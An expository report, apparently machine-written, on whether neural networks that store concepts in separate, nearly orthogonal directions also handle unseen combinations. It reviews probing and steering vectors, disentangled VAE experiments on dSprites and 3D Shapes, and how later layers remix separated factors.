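# Geometric separation of concepts and the composition of learned behaviors in neural networks

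## Concepts as directions, and what it means to combine them

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. A layer with 4,000 units produces 4,000 numbers, which one can treat as a point, or as an arrow from the origin, in a 4,000-dimensional space. Researchers often find that a recognizable property of the input, such as the color of an object or the sentiment of a review, corresponds to movement in one particular direction in this space, called a concept direction. The directions for different concepts are often nearly at right angles to one another. Whether a network that stores its concepts this separately will also handle combinations that were absent from its training data depends a good deal on what counts as handling them.

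### Directions and angles

Suppose a network trained on pictures of colored shapes has a layer with only two units. Making the object red shifts that layer's activations by (3, 1), and making it square shifts them by (−1, 3). Color and shape are factors, which are properties that can vary independently. People who work on language models usually call them "concepts".

The inner product of two vectors multiplies their matching coordinates and adds the results. For red and square it is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0, so the two vectors are orthogonal, meaning they meet at a right angle. Dividing an inner product by the lengths of both vectors gives the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 (opposite) through 0 (orthogonal) to 1 (same direction). If squareness had shifted the activations by (2, 4) instead, the inner product with red would be 10, the cosine similarity about 0.71 and the angle 45 degrees.

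The angle matters because the inner product is also the standard way to measure how much of a concept an activation contains. If we score activations by their inner product with the red direction (3, 1), turning an object red raises its score by 10. Adding the square direction (−1, 3) leaves the score unchanged. If the square direction were (2, 4) instead, adding it would raise the score by 10, so every square would look red by this measure.

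In language models, the vector of interest is usually the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works in the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Each token (a word or piece of a word) starts as a vector. Every layer takes a linear projection of that vector as input, computes something, and adds the result back. The stream at any depth is therefore the starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. An attention head, a component that moves information from one token's vector to another's, often works in only 64 or 128 of them, so two heads can easily write to separate subspaces and never interact. A layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

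Space in the residual stream is still limited. By the same authors' count, halfway through a 50-layer model there are about 100 times as many neurons in earlier layers as the stream has dimensions, which is one reason to expect directions to be nearly but not exactly perpendicular. Information is stored in the stream by addition, but what the layers compute from the stored sum is generally nonlinear, which will be important later in this report.

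### Finding a direction, reading it, adding it

The simplest way to find a concept direction is to record the activations at one layer for texts with the concept and texts without it, average each group, and subtract the second average from the first. If the averages are (5, 4) and (2, 3), the direction is (3, 1). In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) do this for truthfulness, using true and false answers to questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark, and for sentiment, using positive and negative Yelp reviews. Averaging cancels whatever varies in the same way in both groups, but not features that happen to accompany the concept in the sample. If the true answers are also longer, for example, the direction will partly be a direction for length.

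A direction w can be used as a probe or as a steering vector. A probe scores an activation h by taking the inner product of w and h, then applies a threshold to turn the score into a label. This is a simple linear readout, where a readout is any function from activations to labels or decisions. To steer, the researcher replaces h with h + aw, where a sets the strength, and runs the remaining layers on the altered vector. Probing does not change what the model computes, but steering changes everything computed from that point on, including things the researcher did not mean to change. An unintended change in another behavior is called a side effect. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the idea that networks represent concepts as directions, lists being measurable with a probe and being modifiable with a steering vector as separate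 properties.

The direction that best detects a concept can differ from the direction between the average activations with and without it. Suppose the two averages differ by (1, 1), but within each group the activations vary more along the first coordinate (variance 4) than along the second (variance 1). A good probe should give less weight to the noisier first coordinate. When the coordinates are uncorrelated within each group, Fisher's discriminant does this by dividing each coordinate of the difference by its variance. The result is (1/4, 1), which is 31 degrees away from (1, 1). This direction separates the groups very well, but adding it to an activation moves the activation mostly along the second coordinate, whereas real examples of the concept differ from the rest, on average, equally along both.

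Sadeghi and Becker measured the gap in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They varied the direction continuously from the noise-adjusted one to the plain difference of averages, and compared the results at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the directions that worked best for steering were closer to the plain difference than those that worked best for probing.

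The plain difference may not always be the best direction to add. For sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker found that a direction partway along the family steered 27 to 56% more strongly, though the gain shrank or disappeared when they matched the texts used for probing and for steering. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct resolves conflicting instructions, such as a demand for JSON and a demand for plain text. A noise-adjusted difference of averages separated the cases best, but steering along it raised the behavioral measure only from 0.132 to 0.156, while steering along the average of four separately trained probes raised it to 0.530. In both studies, the direction that gave the best separation was not the best one to add.

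*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) offers an explanation, tested on 50 concepts in four models, of why pushing along a concept's direction can work in one sentence and fail in another. The effect of a small push is approximately the product of three quantities: how sensitive the output is to movement along that direction, how much room the context leaves for the concept's words to become more likely, and how well the push aligns with those words in that context. If any of the three is small, the push has little effect. If the last is negative, the push suppresses the concept instead of promoting it. All three quantities depend on the context, so the effect of the same push can change from one sentence to the next.

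### The fourth cell

Two yes/no concepts make a grid of four cells. Let the toy network train on three of them, and test it on the fourth.

| | Not square | Square |
|---|---|---|
| **Not red** | trained, at (0, 0) | trained, at (−1, 3) |
| **Red** | trained, at (3, 1) | tested only, at (2, 4) if the shifts add |

The network has seen red things and squares, but never a red square. Compositional generalization means behaving correctly on unseen combinations like this one. As the number of concepts grows, the share of combinations seen in training shrinks fast. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) treats the general case of k concepts with n values each, which has n^k combinations. Ten concepts with ten values each already give ten billion.

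The position (2, 4) in the table assumes linear factorization, meaning that an activation is the sum of one vector for each concept value. The three trained cells don't guarantee that this holds for the fourth, because the network computes the fourth cell's activation by running its earlier layers on a kind of picture it has never processed.

People who say that a network "combines" red and square may have any of three claims in mind:

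- **Reading.** Probes for red and for square both give the right answer on red squares.
- **Steering.** A researcher can add both directions to an activation, and each has its intended effect without disturbing the other.
- **Behavior.** Given an actual red square, and with nobody intervening, the network does the right thing.

If the shifts add, the toy network passes the reading test. At (2, 4) the scores along (3, 1) and (−1, 3) are both 10, matching those of red things and squares, respectively, in the trained cells. Half of the steering claim also follows from arithmetic, since adding (−1, 3) to a red circle at (3, 1) leaves the red score at 10. But the steering claim is about the network's output, and the later layers that produce it need not process the two shifts separately, even though this layer stores them separately.

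For the behavior claim, suppose the network is trained to ring a bell for a red circle and a blue square, and to stay silent for a blue circle. "Ring if the object is red or square" and "ring if it is exactly one of the two" both fit this training, and they differ only for a red square, which the network was not trained on. The activations in the table, the right angle and the perfect probe scores are compatible with either rule, so no measurement of this layer's geometry could show which rule the network follows or which one its designers wanted.

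Evidence for one claim is therefore not enough to establish the others. A probe may pick up a signal that the later layers never use; *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes such information as possibly "epiphenomenal". Successful steering shows how a model behaves after a researcher changes an activation, but not whether the model would produce that activation by itself on a real input. Correct behavior also doesn't show that a network represents the concepts separately. Under the "or" rule, a network with a single feature for "something other than a blue circle" would ring correctly for red squares without separate representations of red and square.

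Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that the grid's lists of concept values also leave out which attributes belong to which objects and how the objects relate. For example, a cat on a person and a person on a cat contain the same concepts, so a list of those concepts can't distinguish them.

### Where the expectation came from

The modern debate began with an example close to that last one. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think some thoughts can also think certain others. For example, we don't find English speakers who can say that John loves the girl but don't know how to say that the girl loves John. Someone who had memorized a phrase book could easily be in that position, since they could learn any entry without the rest. Fodor and Pylyshyn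 explain that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, so anyone who has the parts and a way of arranging them can think both.

They did not expect neural networks to work this way. They considered and rejected the proposal that a network might represent a thought as a set of active features, such as John-as-agent, loving and Mary-as-patient. If Bill-as-agent, hating and Sally-as-patient are also active, the set does not determine who loves whom. A sum of concept directions has the same weakness, because a sum has no order. They thus made recombination a standard for intelligent systems while arguing that separately stored features would not meet it.

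Machine learning researchers took up the hope and mostly set the objection aside. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, proposed that learning algorithms should disentangle the underlying factors of the data. One assumption they thought worth building in was that what a system learns about one factor mostly "generalizes in many configurations of the other factors". They presented this as a prior about how the world produces data, not as a result about what trained networks do.

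A group at Google DeepMind built a research program on this hope. In *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning*, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2016) trained an image model on drawings of hearts, ovals and squares that varied in position, size and rotation. The full set had 737,280 images. In one experiment they removed certain combinations, including every small square, which left about 55% of the data. They then gave a simple linear classifier pairs of images from the removed combinations. The images in each pair differed in one factor, and the classifier had to identify that factor from the change in the model's internal code. It did well when the model was trained with a penalty that encouraged separate factors, and much worse without the penalty. This was good early evidence on unseen combinations, but it only tested whether the factors could be read from the code.

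The follow-up, *β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017), gives the definition most people learned, that single units in a disentangled representation respond to single factors and stay relatively unaffected by the others. Its example is a simulator that can draw a small green apple and can therefore also draw a small red one or a big green one. A classifier that relied only on the part of the code for shape would keep working when size or color changed. *β-VAE* also cautions that principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, produces perpendicular axes for almost any data, but those axes do not generally line up with the factors that generated the data. *SCAN* (2017) sets out the larger goal of building an exponentially large number of new concepts from a finite set of visual primitives.

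Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) later made the idea precise in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*. A representation is disentangled if it splits into independent subspaces and each kind of change in the world, such as a change of color, moves only its own subspace. Independence is a weaker condition than orthogonality, since two arrows at 45 degrees are independent but not orthogonal. The definition also implies that some factors cannot be disentangled. Turning an object 90 degrees about one axis and then about another gives a different result from doing it in the opposite order, so rotations about the three axes have to share a subspace. Higgins and colleagues expected disentangling to bring, among other benefits, better generalization from "novel recombinations of values within the subspaces". *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*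 (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes the link between disentangling and recombination as a widely held assumption and reports that it failed.

### Why combinations matter for safety

Developers who want a language model to follow safety rules can write training examples for each rule separately, but several rules often apply to the same request. *MOSAIC* (2026), which presents a method for switching safety categories on and off with trained control tokens, notes that K categories have 2^K − 1 non-empty subsets. Ten categories give 1,023 subsets and twenty give 1,048,575. The method limits the amount of training data by fixing the number of examples for each subset size and dividing them evenly among the subsets of that size. With twenty categories there are 184,756 subsets of ten, so 10,000 examples for that size would leave at least 174,756 subsets without any. *Compliance2LoRA*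 (2026) describes the same combinatorial explosion for developers who train a separate model for every subset of policies, where the number of models to maintain grows along with the data.

Most combinations of rules will therefore be fourth cells, and a developer needs to know whether the behavior claim holds for them. If separate directions guaranteed correct behavior, the developer could measure a few angles instead of running a million tests. The bell example gives reason to doubt that they do, and safety rules have the same structure whenever one is an exception to another. Suppose a model has learned to refuse questions about lethal doses of medicines and, separately, to answer frankly in a medical emergency. A parent whose child has just swallowed a bottle of pills asks how many would be fatal. Both rules apply, and the training examples for each don't determine which should take priority.

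## Image models that separate factors and still fail on new combinations

Image models are well suited to testing whether separated concepts lead to correct combinations, because researchers can draw the training images by computer. They then know every factor of every image and can choose exactly which combinations to leave out. From 2016 to 2023, many of these tests used variational autoencoders.

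### How autoencoders learn separate factors

A variational autoencoder, or VAE, has two networks. The encoder turns an image into a short code, often ten numbers long, and the decoder redraws the image from the code. The code is slightly random because the encoder outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each unit of the code, and the decoder receives a number drawn from the normal distribution with that mean and variance.

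Training minimizes the sum of the error in the redrawn image and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the encoder's distribution and a standard normal distribution. For one unit, the divergence is ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1). A unit that doesn't depend on the image can keep μ = 0 and σ² = 1, which makes its penalty zero. A unit that records something precisely, say with μ = 2 and σ² = 0.01, has a penalty of about 3.8. Training therefore favors keeping information in the code only if it reduces the image error by more than it increases the penalty.

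β-VAE multiplies the second term by a number β. A higher β leaves less information in the code, and under this pressure single units often end up tracking single factors, although the redrawn images get worse. FactorVAE, which Kim and Mnih introduced in 2018, instead adds a third term to the ordinary VAE, γ times the "total correlation" of the units. This measures how far the units are from being statistically independent. For two units that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, it is 0 bits if they vary independently and 1 bit if they always agree. Computing it for a real code is hard, so FactorVAE trains another network to distinguish real codes from codes made by shuffling each unit's values among images. The better that network does, the more the units depend on one another.

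Neither method separates the factors perfectly, so researchers need a score for how well they are separated. A common one is DCI, by Eastwood and Williams. In the version that Montero, Ludwig and colleagues used in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (2021), a linear regression predicts each factor from the code, and the sizes of its coefficients measure how important each unit is for each factor. A unit's score is 1 minus the entropy of its importance across the factors, scaled so that an even spread gives 0. With two factors, a unit that matters only for shape scores 1, and a unit with 90% of its importance for shape and 10% for position scores 0.53. The model's score is a weighted average over its units.

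### Squares on the right-hand side

Montero and colleagues tested whether models with higher scores also do better on unseen combinations, using two public sets of images. dSprites has black-and-white squares, ellipses and hearts that vary in size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. 3D Shapes has objects in a room and varies each object's shape, size, color and angle, as well as the colors of the floor and wall. They removed images from each set in three ways.

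| Removed from training | dSprites | 3D Shapes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One combination of all factors | Ellipses of certain sizes and angles in one corner | Cylinders of one size and angle, with floor, wall and object all from the upper half of the color scale | All models redrew them |
| A whole range | All squares in the right half of the image | All oblong objects colored from the upper half of the scale | All models failed, with occasional exceptions |
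| Values never seen at all (extrapolation) | Everything in the right half | All floors colored from the upper half | All models failed |

In the second test, the training data included squares on the left and other shapes on the right, so it contained both parts of every new combination. Removing large squares and squares turned by more than 90 degrees from the training data also gave very similar results. The third test is not really about combination, because recombining familiar values cannot produce a new one.

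They trained six models on each set: a plain VAE, β-VAEs with β at 8 and 12, and FactorVAEs with γ at 20, 50 and 100. For each model they reported the most disentangled of three runs. Disentanglement scores varied widely but were unrelated to success on the new combinations. In the first test the less disentangled models tended to produce better images, because at β = 12 small ellipses often came out as circles.

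A seventh model had no encoder. The researchers trained its decoder directly on the true factor values, so its code for a square on the right was correct by construction. Its error on the held-out images was lower than that of the other models, but it still didn't draw the combination of shape and position missing from its training data. This is the strongest result in the paper, because poor separation of the factors can't explain the failure.

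The models with mixed codes tended to draw a blob in the right place, which keeps the average pixel error low. The more separated ones drew a clean but wrong shape, usually the most similar shape they had seen at that position. *Right for the Right Latent Factors* (2022) describes similar substitutions on 3D Shapes, where the color is about right but the shape is the one paired with that color in training. It treats these substitutions as evidence of entangled codes and reports better results from a method that separates the factors. But Montero's highly separated models made the same kind of mistake, so the mistake alone doesn't show that a code is entangled.

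Redrawing a picture may give a model no reason to learn how factors combine, so Montero and colleagues built a harder task. The model receives two images and an instruction naming one factor, and it has to redraw the first image with that factor changed to match the second. Training on this task produced well-separated codes without any extra penalty. The average error still rose from 50 on training images to 346 on held-out images when a whole range of combinations was missing from training, but it did not rise when only one combination was missing.

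They concluded that the models succeed when a new combination is similar to ones seen in training. The first dSprites test removes one of 243 blocks of combinations, so the models still see the neighboring blocks. The few successes in the second test also fit this explanation. Models sometimes succeeded with an oblong object in cyan, which is close to the green they had seen on that shape, and did worse in magenta.

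Earlier papers had reported success with new combinations. *Structured Disentangled Representations* (Esmaeili, Wu and colleagues, 2018) removed some styles of handwritten digit from training, such as thick sevens or narrow zeros, and the model could still redraw them. *SCAN* could draw a room with a white suitcase, blue walls and a magenta floor, a combination that was not in its training data. Montero's group replied that the first study didn't compare its model with a less separated one, and that the second didn't make clear how much was missing from training. If only that one combination was missing, the result matches that of their own first test.

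This reply doesn't cover the 2016 success of Higgins and colleagues with small squares, a whole range that was missing from training. But the task there was to name the factor that had changed, which is much easier than drawing the missing square. In another test in the same paper, a separated model trained on hearts, ovals and squares could recover the position and rotation of new shapes such as mushrooms, though it somewhat confused what they were. Again, information about position carried over better than the drawing of shape.

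### Whether the encoder or the decoder fails

A model can redraw an image wrongly because the encoder gave it the wrong code or because the decoder produced the wrong image from a correct code. In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) checked where the encoder placed unseen combinations. They again used the two-image task, with models that had very high separation scores, typically above 0.95. Each factor had its own unit on the training images, but the codes for unseen combinations were shifted toward those of familiar combinations and often overlapped them. The effect was clearest on dSprites and 3D Shapes and weaker on a third set, MPI3D, which shows objects on a robot arm.

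Encoders trained without a decoder to output the true factor values also failed on new combinations. So did encoders retrained with some combinations missing, even when paired with a frozen decoder that had been trained on all of them. The encoder therefore fails too, and a high score on familiar images is weak evidence of how a network will encode unfamiliar ones. In the first section's toy grid, the encoder would not place the red square at (2, 4).

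A different decoder helped only in the simpler of two tests. *Spatial Broadcast Decoder* (Watters, Matthey and colleagues, 2019) describes a decoder that copies the code to every position in the image and attaches that position's coordinates, so it has less to learn about location. The paper reports better generalization outside the training data. In the 2022 study, Montero and colleagues reproduced this success with circles missing from the middle of the picture. The same design failed when they varied the shape, using triangles and squares, and removed only the squares from the middle.

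Whether the models succeeded depended on how the factors in the missing combinations affect the image. Floor color and wall color determine different pixels, so a network can learn each separately and combine the results. Shape and position jointly determine whether a given pixel is white, and the researchers call such combinations "interactive". When they removed combinations of floor and wall color, or of object shape and background color, the models drew the missing images correctly and the codes were in the right place. Two more specialized models, one with separate discrete units for factors like shape and one designed to learn how transformations combine, still failed on interactive combinations.

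The negative result is narrower than it first seemed, because highly separated models can handle a whole missing range if the factors don't interact. But then a model has to learn almost nothing about how factors combine, since each part of the picture depends on only one factor.

### Naming the factors instead of drawing them

Drawing an image is hard, and the code may contain the right information even when the decoder can't use it. Several studies therefore tested only whether models could output the factor values.

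In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) trained more than 2,000 models with 17 methods. The models included many ordinary networks trained on labels, as well as models from four methods that aim at separated codes, with a small network on top to predict the factors. Each training set had about 30% of the images. One split left a corner of the space of factor values out of training. Accuracy on this split was generally lower than on a random split, with the largest drop on photographs of real objects.

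Models that separated the factors better also tended to predict better here, with a correlation of 0.63, but the separated models did worse overall than ordinary networks trained on labels. When the researchers built a perfectly separated code from the true factors, predictions from it were almost perfect on every test (an R² of at least 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average).

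This result is compatible with the failure of Montero's decoder, which also had a perfect code, because the two networks had different tasks. A network can read the position from a perfect code by copying one unit, but to draw a square on the right, it has to compute each pixel from several units together. Perfect separation solves the first problem almost by definition, but not necessarily the second. Schott's group also left shape out of their splits because shapes have no natural order, so they didn't test the factor that gave Montero's models the most trouble.

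Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022), in *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*, trained simple linear readouts on small sets of labeled images, some with only 100 to 1,000. More pressure to separate factors made the readouts worse on new combinations, and in most cases β = 0, which removes the KL penalty, worked best. The layers just before and after the code often gave better readouts than the code itself. Models that passed messages made of discrete symbols, somewhat like words, did better than the VAEs when labels were scarce.

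Montero's group grant that separated codes can help later models learn some tasks from fewer examples. Their evidence came from other tasks, and Xu's results show that the benefit doesn't hold everywhere. The test by Xu's group was also fairly mild. They trained on a random tenth of the combinations, and even the rarest pairing of two values in their version of dSprites, an exact horizontal and vertical position, occurs in 180 images, so about 18 of those would be in the training set. The full combinations in the test images were new, but the model had almost certainly seen every pair of values together.

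Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, left out every image with a particular combination of shape and size, trained a VAE on the rest, and then trained a small classifier to identify shape and size from the VAE's encoding. With β-VAE on dSprites, the classifier got both right 89% of the time on randomly chosen test images and 0% on the missing combinations, after correction for chance. On 3D Shapes, the figures were nearly 100% and 15%. The best model reached about 30% on the missing combinations. A model trained with labels and a reserved group of units for each factor scored 0% on them in all three datasets.

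Some of this may be due to the classifier, which never saw small squares either and could have learned that small things are not squares. To check, Mahon's group tried a linear classifier, which they argue could not learn such a rule, and it did even worse. This is weak evidence because the linear classifier also did badly on ordinary dSprites images, averaging only 46% with β-VAE compared with 89% for the nonlinear one. It might therefore do badly on the missing pairs for unrelated reasons.

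### Problems with the scores

Mahon and colleagues also argue that the usual scores overestimate separation, for two reasons. First, most of them match each factor to its most informative unit without checking whether another factor has the same match. Suppose a unit is 0 for blue squares, 1 for yellow circles and random for everything else. It predicts both color and shape with 75% accuracy, and if the other units are noise, these scores will match it to both. Second, the scores are based on one unit at a time, so they leave out information that several units hold jointly. For example, if shape is "square" exactly when units 1 and 2 differ, the two units together determine shape even though neither is informative alone.

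Their own measures avoid this by assigning each factor its own unit. One measure is how well that unit predicts the factor, and the other is how much accuracy drops when that unit is removed. For β-VAE on 3D Shapes, the drop averaged only 8 points, so most of the information was still available in other units. Models that people had called disentangled were less separated than their scores suggested.

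Across models and image sets, the single-unit measure correlated at 0.85 with success on new pairs, compared with 0.49 for DCI and 0.11 for another common score. Mahon and colleagues take this as evidence against Montero's claim that separation and generalization are unrelated. They add that pixel error is a poor measure of what the encoder represents. Both points partly weaken the 2021 study, but the 2022 follow-up examined the codes themselves. Nearly every model failed on the other two image sets, so the correlations depend almost entirely on 3D Shapes and show that separation helps somewhat among models that mostly fail.

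*Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023) proposed a different explanation, that one number per factor is too little. Yang, Wang and colleagues gave each factor a vector of several numbers and trained linear readouts on random splits like Xu's. On 3D Shapes, accuracy rose from 39% to 96% for FactorVAE. For β-TCVAE, a related model, it rose from 47% to 98% even though the DCI score fell from 0.65 to 0.31. Repeating each number in the code of an already trained model had no effect, so the gain came from what the models learned with the larger code. The splits were again the mild kind, so this doesn't show that vectors would help with squares on the right.

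Their most useful experiment used artificial codes made from the true factors:

| Code | DCI score | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| True factor values | 0.99 | 99% |
| Factors mixed by a random invertible matrix | 0.18 | 100% |
| Factors separate, but test images rescaled and shifted | 0.99 | 75% |

The matrix spreads every factor over many units, which ruins the separation score, but a linear readout can easily undo the mixing. In the last row each factor still has its own unit, so the score stays high, but the readout fails because it learned its thresholds on codes that were in a different place. This is close to what Montero and colleagues saw in their encoders in 2022, where unseen combinations were encoded away from their expected positions. A separation score doesn't measure whether a readout can recover the factors, or whether the codes for new combinations will fall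 where the readout's thresholds still work.

### Newer models and stricter splits

Later work has had more success by changing how the network computes. Montero, Bowers and Malhotra (2024), in *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation*, tested Slot Attention, a model that divides an image among several "slots" and draws each one separately. It could redraw oblong objects in colors that training had never paired with that shape, with an average error of 10, compared with 180 for an ordinary autoencoder. Hearts at rotations left out of training came out recognizable but flawed. The researchers suspected the flaws arose because small details, such as the heart's notch, had never appeared at those angles in training.

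To test this they used pentominoes, shapes made of five squares, which have only straight edges and right angles. A simplified version of the model could now redraw familiar shapes at missing rotations, and even three shapes it had never seen. A linear classifier could not read the shape from the model's code, and a nonlinear classifier was 98% accurate on familiar combinations but 50% accurate on the missing ones. The model could therefore draw new combinations even though neither classifier could reliably read their shape from its code. Montero's 2021 decoder had the opposite problem, because it was given a perfect code and couldn't use it to draw new combinations. Most of these experiments used a single training run, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain.

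In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 networks to name factors from labeled images and varied how many combinations were missing from the training data. In their hardest combination test, some pairs of values never occur together in training, while in the easier ones every pair occurs and only larger combinations are new. On dSprites and 3D Shapes, most models scored close to 100% on the easier tests and struggled on the hardest. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement between earlier studies, since a study that removes a few complete combinations and one that removes every image with a given pair of values can reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

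Giving each factor a completely separate sub-network raised accuracy on the hardest test from 42% to 71% on MPI3D and from 25% to 54% on CLEVR, a set of rendered scenes. Even with complete separation, the networks got many new combinations wrong, and this design can make a model up to seven times as large. A smaller design, which separates only the first layer and adds at most 16% to the model's size, achieved 54% on both datasets.

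Whether disentanglement helps generalization was still an open question in August 2026. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) describes the link as unclear and concentrates on interacting factors as the hard case. Other researchers have moved on to large pretrained models. *Support Operation Factorization* (2026) removes one cell of a grid at a time and tests readouts on vision encoders that it leaves unchanged. Uselis and colleagues cite a study in which more disentangled versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, did better on unseen pairs of attributes and objects. For networks trained from scratch, Liang and colleagues trace the failure to later layers, which mix the separated factors again.

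## How later layers mix separated factors again

Montero's 2021 decoder received the true factor values and still couldn't draw a square on the right. Liang and colleagues studied the same kind of failure in a simpler task with two factors, which let them follow both through every layer.

### Drawing a spot from two inputs

The network receives a horizontal position x and a vertical position y, and has to draw a soft round spot there on an empty grid of, for example, 28 by 28 pixels. The researchers removed from the training data every spot centered in a square block in the middle of the image. Each x and each y still occurs in training. For example, the network sees x = 14 when the spot is near the top or bottom of the image, but never when it is in the middle. In other runs, the missing block was in a corner.

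The model has no encoder, so the factors are separate at the input by construction. The researchers tried one-hot, "bump", ramp and positional codes for the coordinates x and y. The one-hot code gives each coordinate 28 units and turns on exactly one of them. The bump code uses the same 56 units but also turns on the neighbors of the chosen unit, more weakly with distance. The ramp code has one unit per coordinate, whose activity rises with the coordinate. In all four codes, x and y have their own units, so changes in x and y move the input in perpendicular directions. The main decoder was a four-layer convolutional network with about 315,000 parameters. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position of the image. The researchers also tried a fully connected network of similar size.

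The networks failed with every code, though with some codes they could draw spots just inside the missing block, where the spots overlapped with those from training. Further in, they drew several spots instead of one, each at either the requested x or the requested y.

### A lookup that matches either coordinate

To find the source of the extra spots, Liang and colleagues ran the network twice, once with the requested x and the average of all the y codes in training, and once with the requested y and the average x code. The sum of the two images closely resembled the network's output for the actual request. The network seems to reproduce training images with the right x and others with the right y, and overlay them.

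They describe this with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are and so how much one training image contributes to the answer for a new request. Their "binary" kernel counts a training image as similar if either coordinate matches. The similarity is a + b − ab, where a is 1 if the x values match and 0 otherwise, and b is the same for y.

| Training image compared with the request | Either coordinate may match (binary kernel) | Both must match |
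|---|---|---|
| Same x, same y | 1 | 1 |
| Same x, different y | 1 | 0 |
| Different x, same y | 1 | 0 |
| Different x, different y | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the missing block covers positions 10 to 17 on both axes and the request is (14, 14). Twenty training positions share its x coordinate, another twenty share its y coordinate, and none share both. Each of the forty gets a weight of 1/40, so the kernel predicts a faint cross with a gap in the middle, where the spot should be. If both coordinates had to match, no training image would qualify and the picture would be blank. The kernel weights all matching images equally, but the real networks often gave more weight to the nearest ones and so drew a few distinct spots instead of a cross. The pattern of overlaps between the networks' pictures resembled the kernel's, more clearly for the bump code than for the ramp code.

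The network uses the separate inputs here, since it looks up x and y independently. But it combines the results with "or" when the task needs "and". The bell-ringing network in the first section could likewise have learned the wrong rule from perfectly separated features.

The same kind of lookup can occur with a single factor. Liang and colleagues trained a network to draw a handwritten 4 at any angle except those between 160 and 200 degrees. For the missing angles, it produced a blend of the images at 160 and 200 degrees. The superimposed spots may therefore result from a general tendency to average memorized images rather than from a problem specific to combining factors.

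### Following the angle through the layers

At any layer, a small step in x changes the activations in some direction, and so does a small step in y. The Jacobian matrix J has these two change vectors as its columns. Multiplying it by its own transpose gives the metric g = JᵀJ, a 2 × 2 matrix of inner products. Its entries g_xx and g_yy are the squared lengths of the two vectors, and g_xy is their inner product, which is zero if they are orthogonal. Liang and colleagues define the factorization score at a position as

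1 − |g_xy| / (|g_xx| + |g_yy|).

Suppose a layer has two units, one equal to x and the other equal to y. A step in x changes the activations by (1, 0) and a step in y by (0, 1), so g_xy = 0 and the score is 1. In the next layer, let the first unit compute x + y while the second copies y. A step in x still gives (1, 0), but a step in y now gives (1, 1). Then g_xx = 1, g_yy = 2 and g_xy = 1, so the score is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. The angle has fallen from 90 to 45 degrees. A later layer could still recover x by subtracting the second unit from the first, so no information has been lost.

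The score can't fall below 0.5, because the inner product of two vectors is never larger than the average of their squared lengths. It also stays high when one vector is much longer than the other. For example, steps of (10, 0) and (1, 0) have a score of 0.90 even though they point in the same direction.

In the convolutional networks, the score declined gradually with depth for both the bump code and the ramp code, as did the accuracy of linear probes for x and y. Shallow networks with the ramp code had a sharper drop, probably because they have to expand two numbers into a whole image in fewer steps. In the fully connected networks, the decline was smoother but larger.

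The researchers also mapped how much each layer stretches or shrinks small areas of the grid of positions, using the square root of the determinant of g. This quantity differs from mixing, since it is 1 at both layers in the example above. The maps became visibly distorted with depth, especially over the missing block. The researchers propose that the training images form a surface with a hole, and that the layers bend the intact grid of inputs to fit that surface. The convolutional and fully connected networks distorted the missing region in opposite ways, but the researchers expect the same conclusions to hold for both.

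This is good evidence that the factors mix again after the input, but weaker evidence that the mixing causes the wrong pictures. The score declined gradually, while the network failed almost completely in the middle of the block. In the rotation experiment, the network failed even though its internal representations stayed smooth.

A high score at every layer wouldn't guarantee the right picture either, because a network could keep the two factors perfectly separate all the way to the output and still draw a cross instead of a round spot. When a spot moves sideways, the pixels change in a direction perpendicular to the change when it moves up, so a correct picture has a score of 1 (away from the edges of the image). A cross made of one full vertical stripe and one full horizontal stripe also has a score of 1, because moving the vertical stripe brightens one side as much as it darkens the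 other. These changes cancel along any row, so their inner product with the changes from moving the horizontal stripe is zero.

### Drawing each factor in the output space

Liang and colleagues found two ways to make the networks draw spots in the missing region. Both use what they call forced rendering, which encourages the network to represent each factor as a picture before combining the two.

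The first method changes the architecture. Each value of x and each value of y gets its own N × N matrix, the same shape as the image, and later layers combine the matrices for the requested x and y. Ideally, the matrix for x = 14 would be a vertical stripe at that position. The architecture alone wasn't enough, so the researchers wrote each matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each the product of a row profile and a column profile, and added two penalties. An entropy penalty favors matrices in which a few patterns have nearly all the strength. The entropy is about 1.39 when four patterns have equal strength and 0 when one pattern has all of it. A variance penalty discourages variation along each profile, which makes it harder to memorize individual positions.

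| Penalties | Error on training positions | Error on missing positions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Lowest | Highest |
| Entropy only | Not singled out | Slightly better |
| Variance only | Higher | Much better |
| Both | Low | Lowest |

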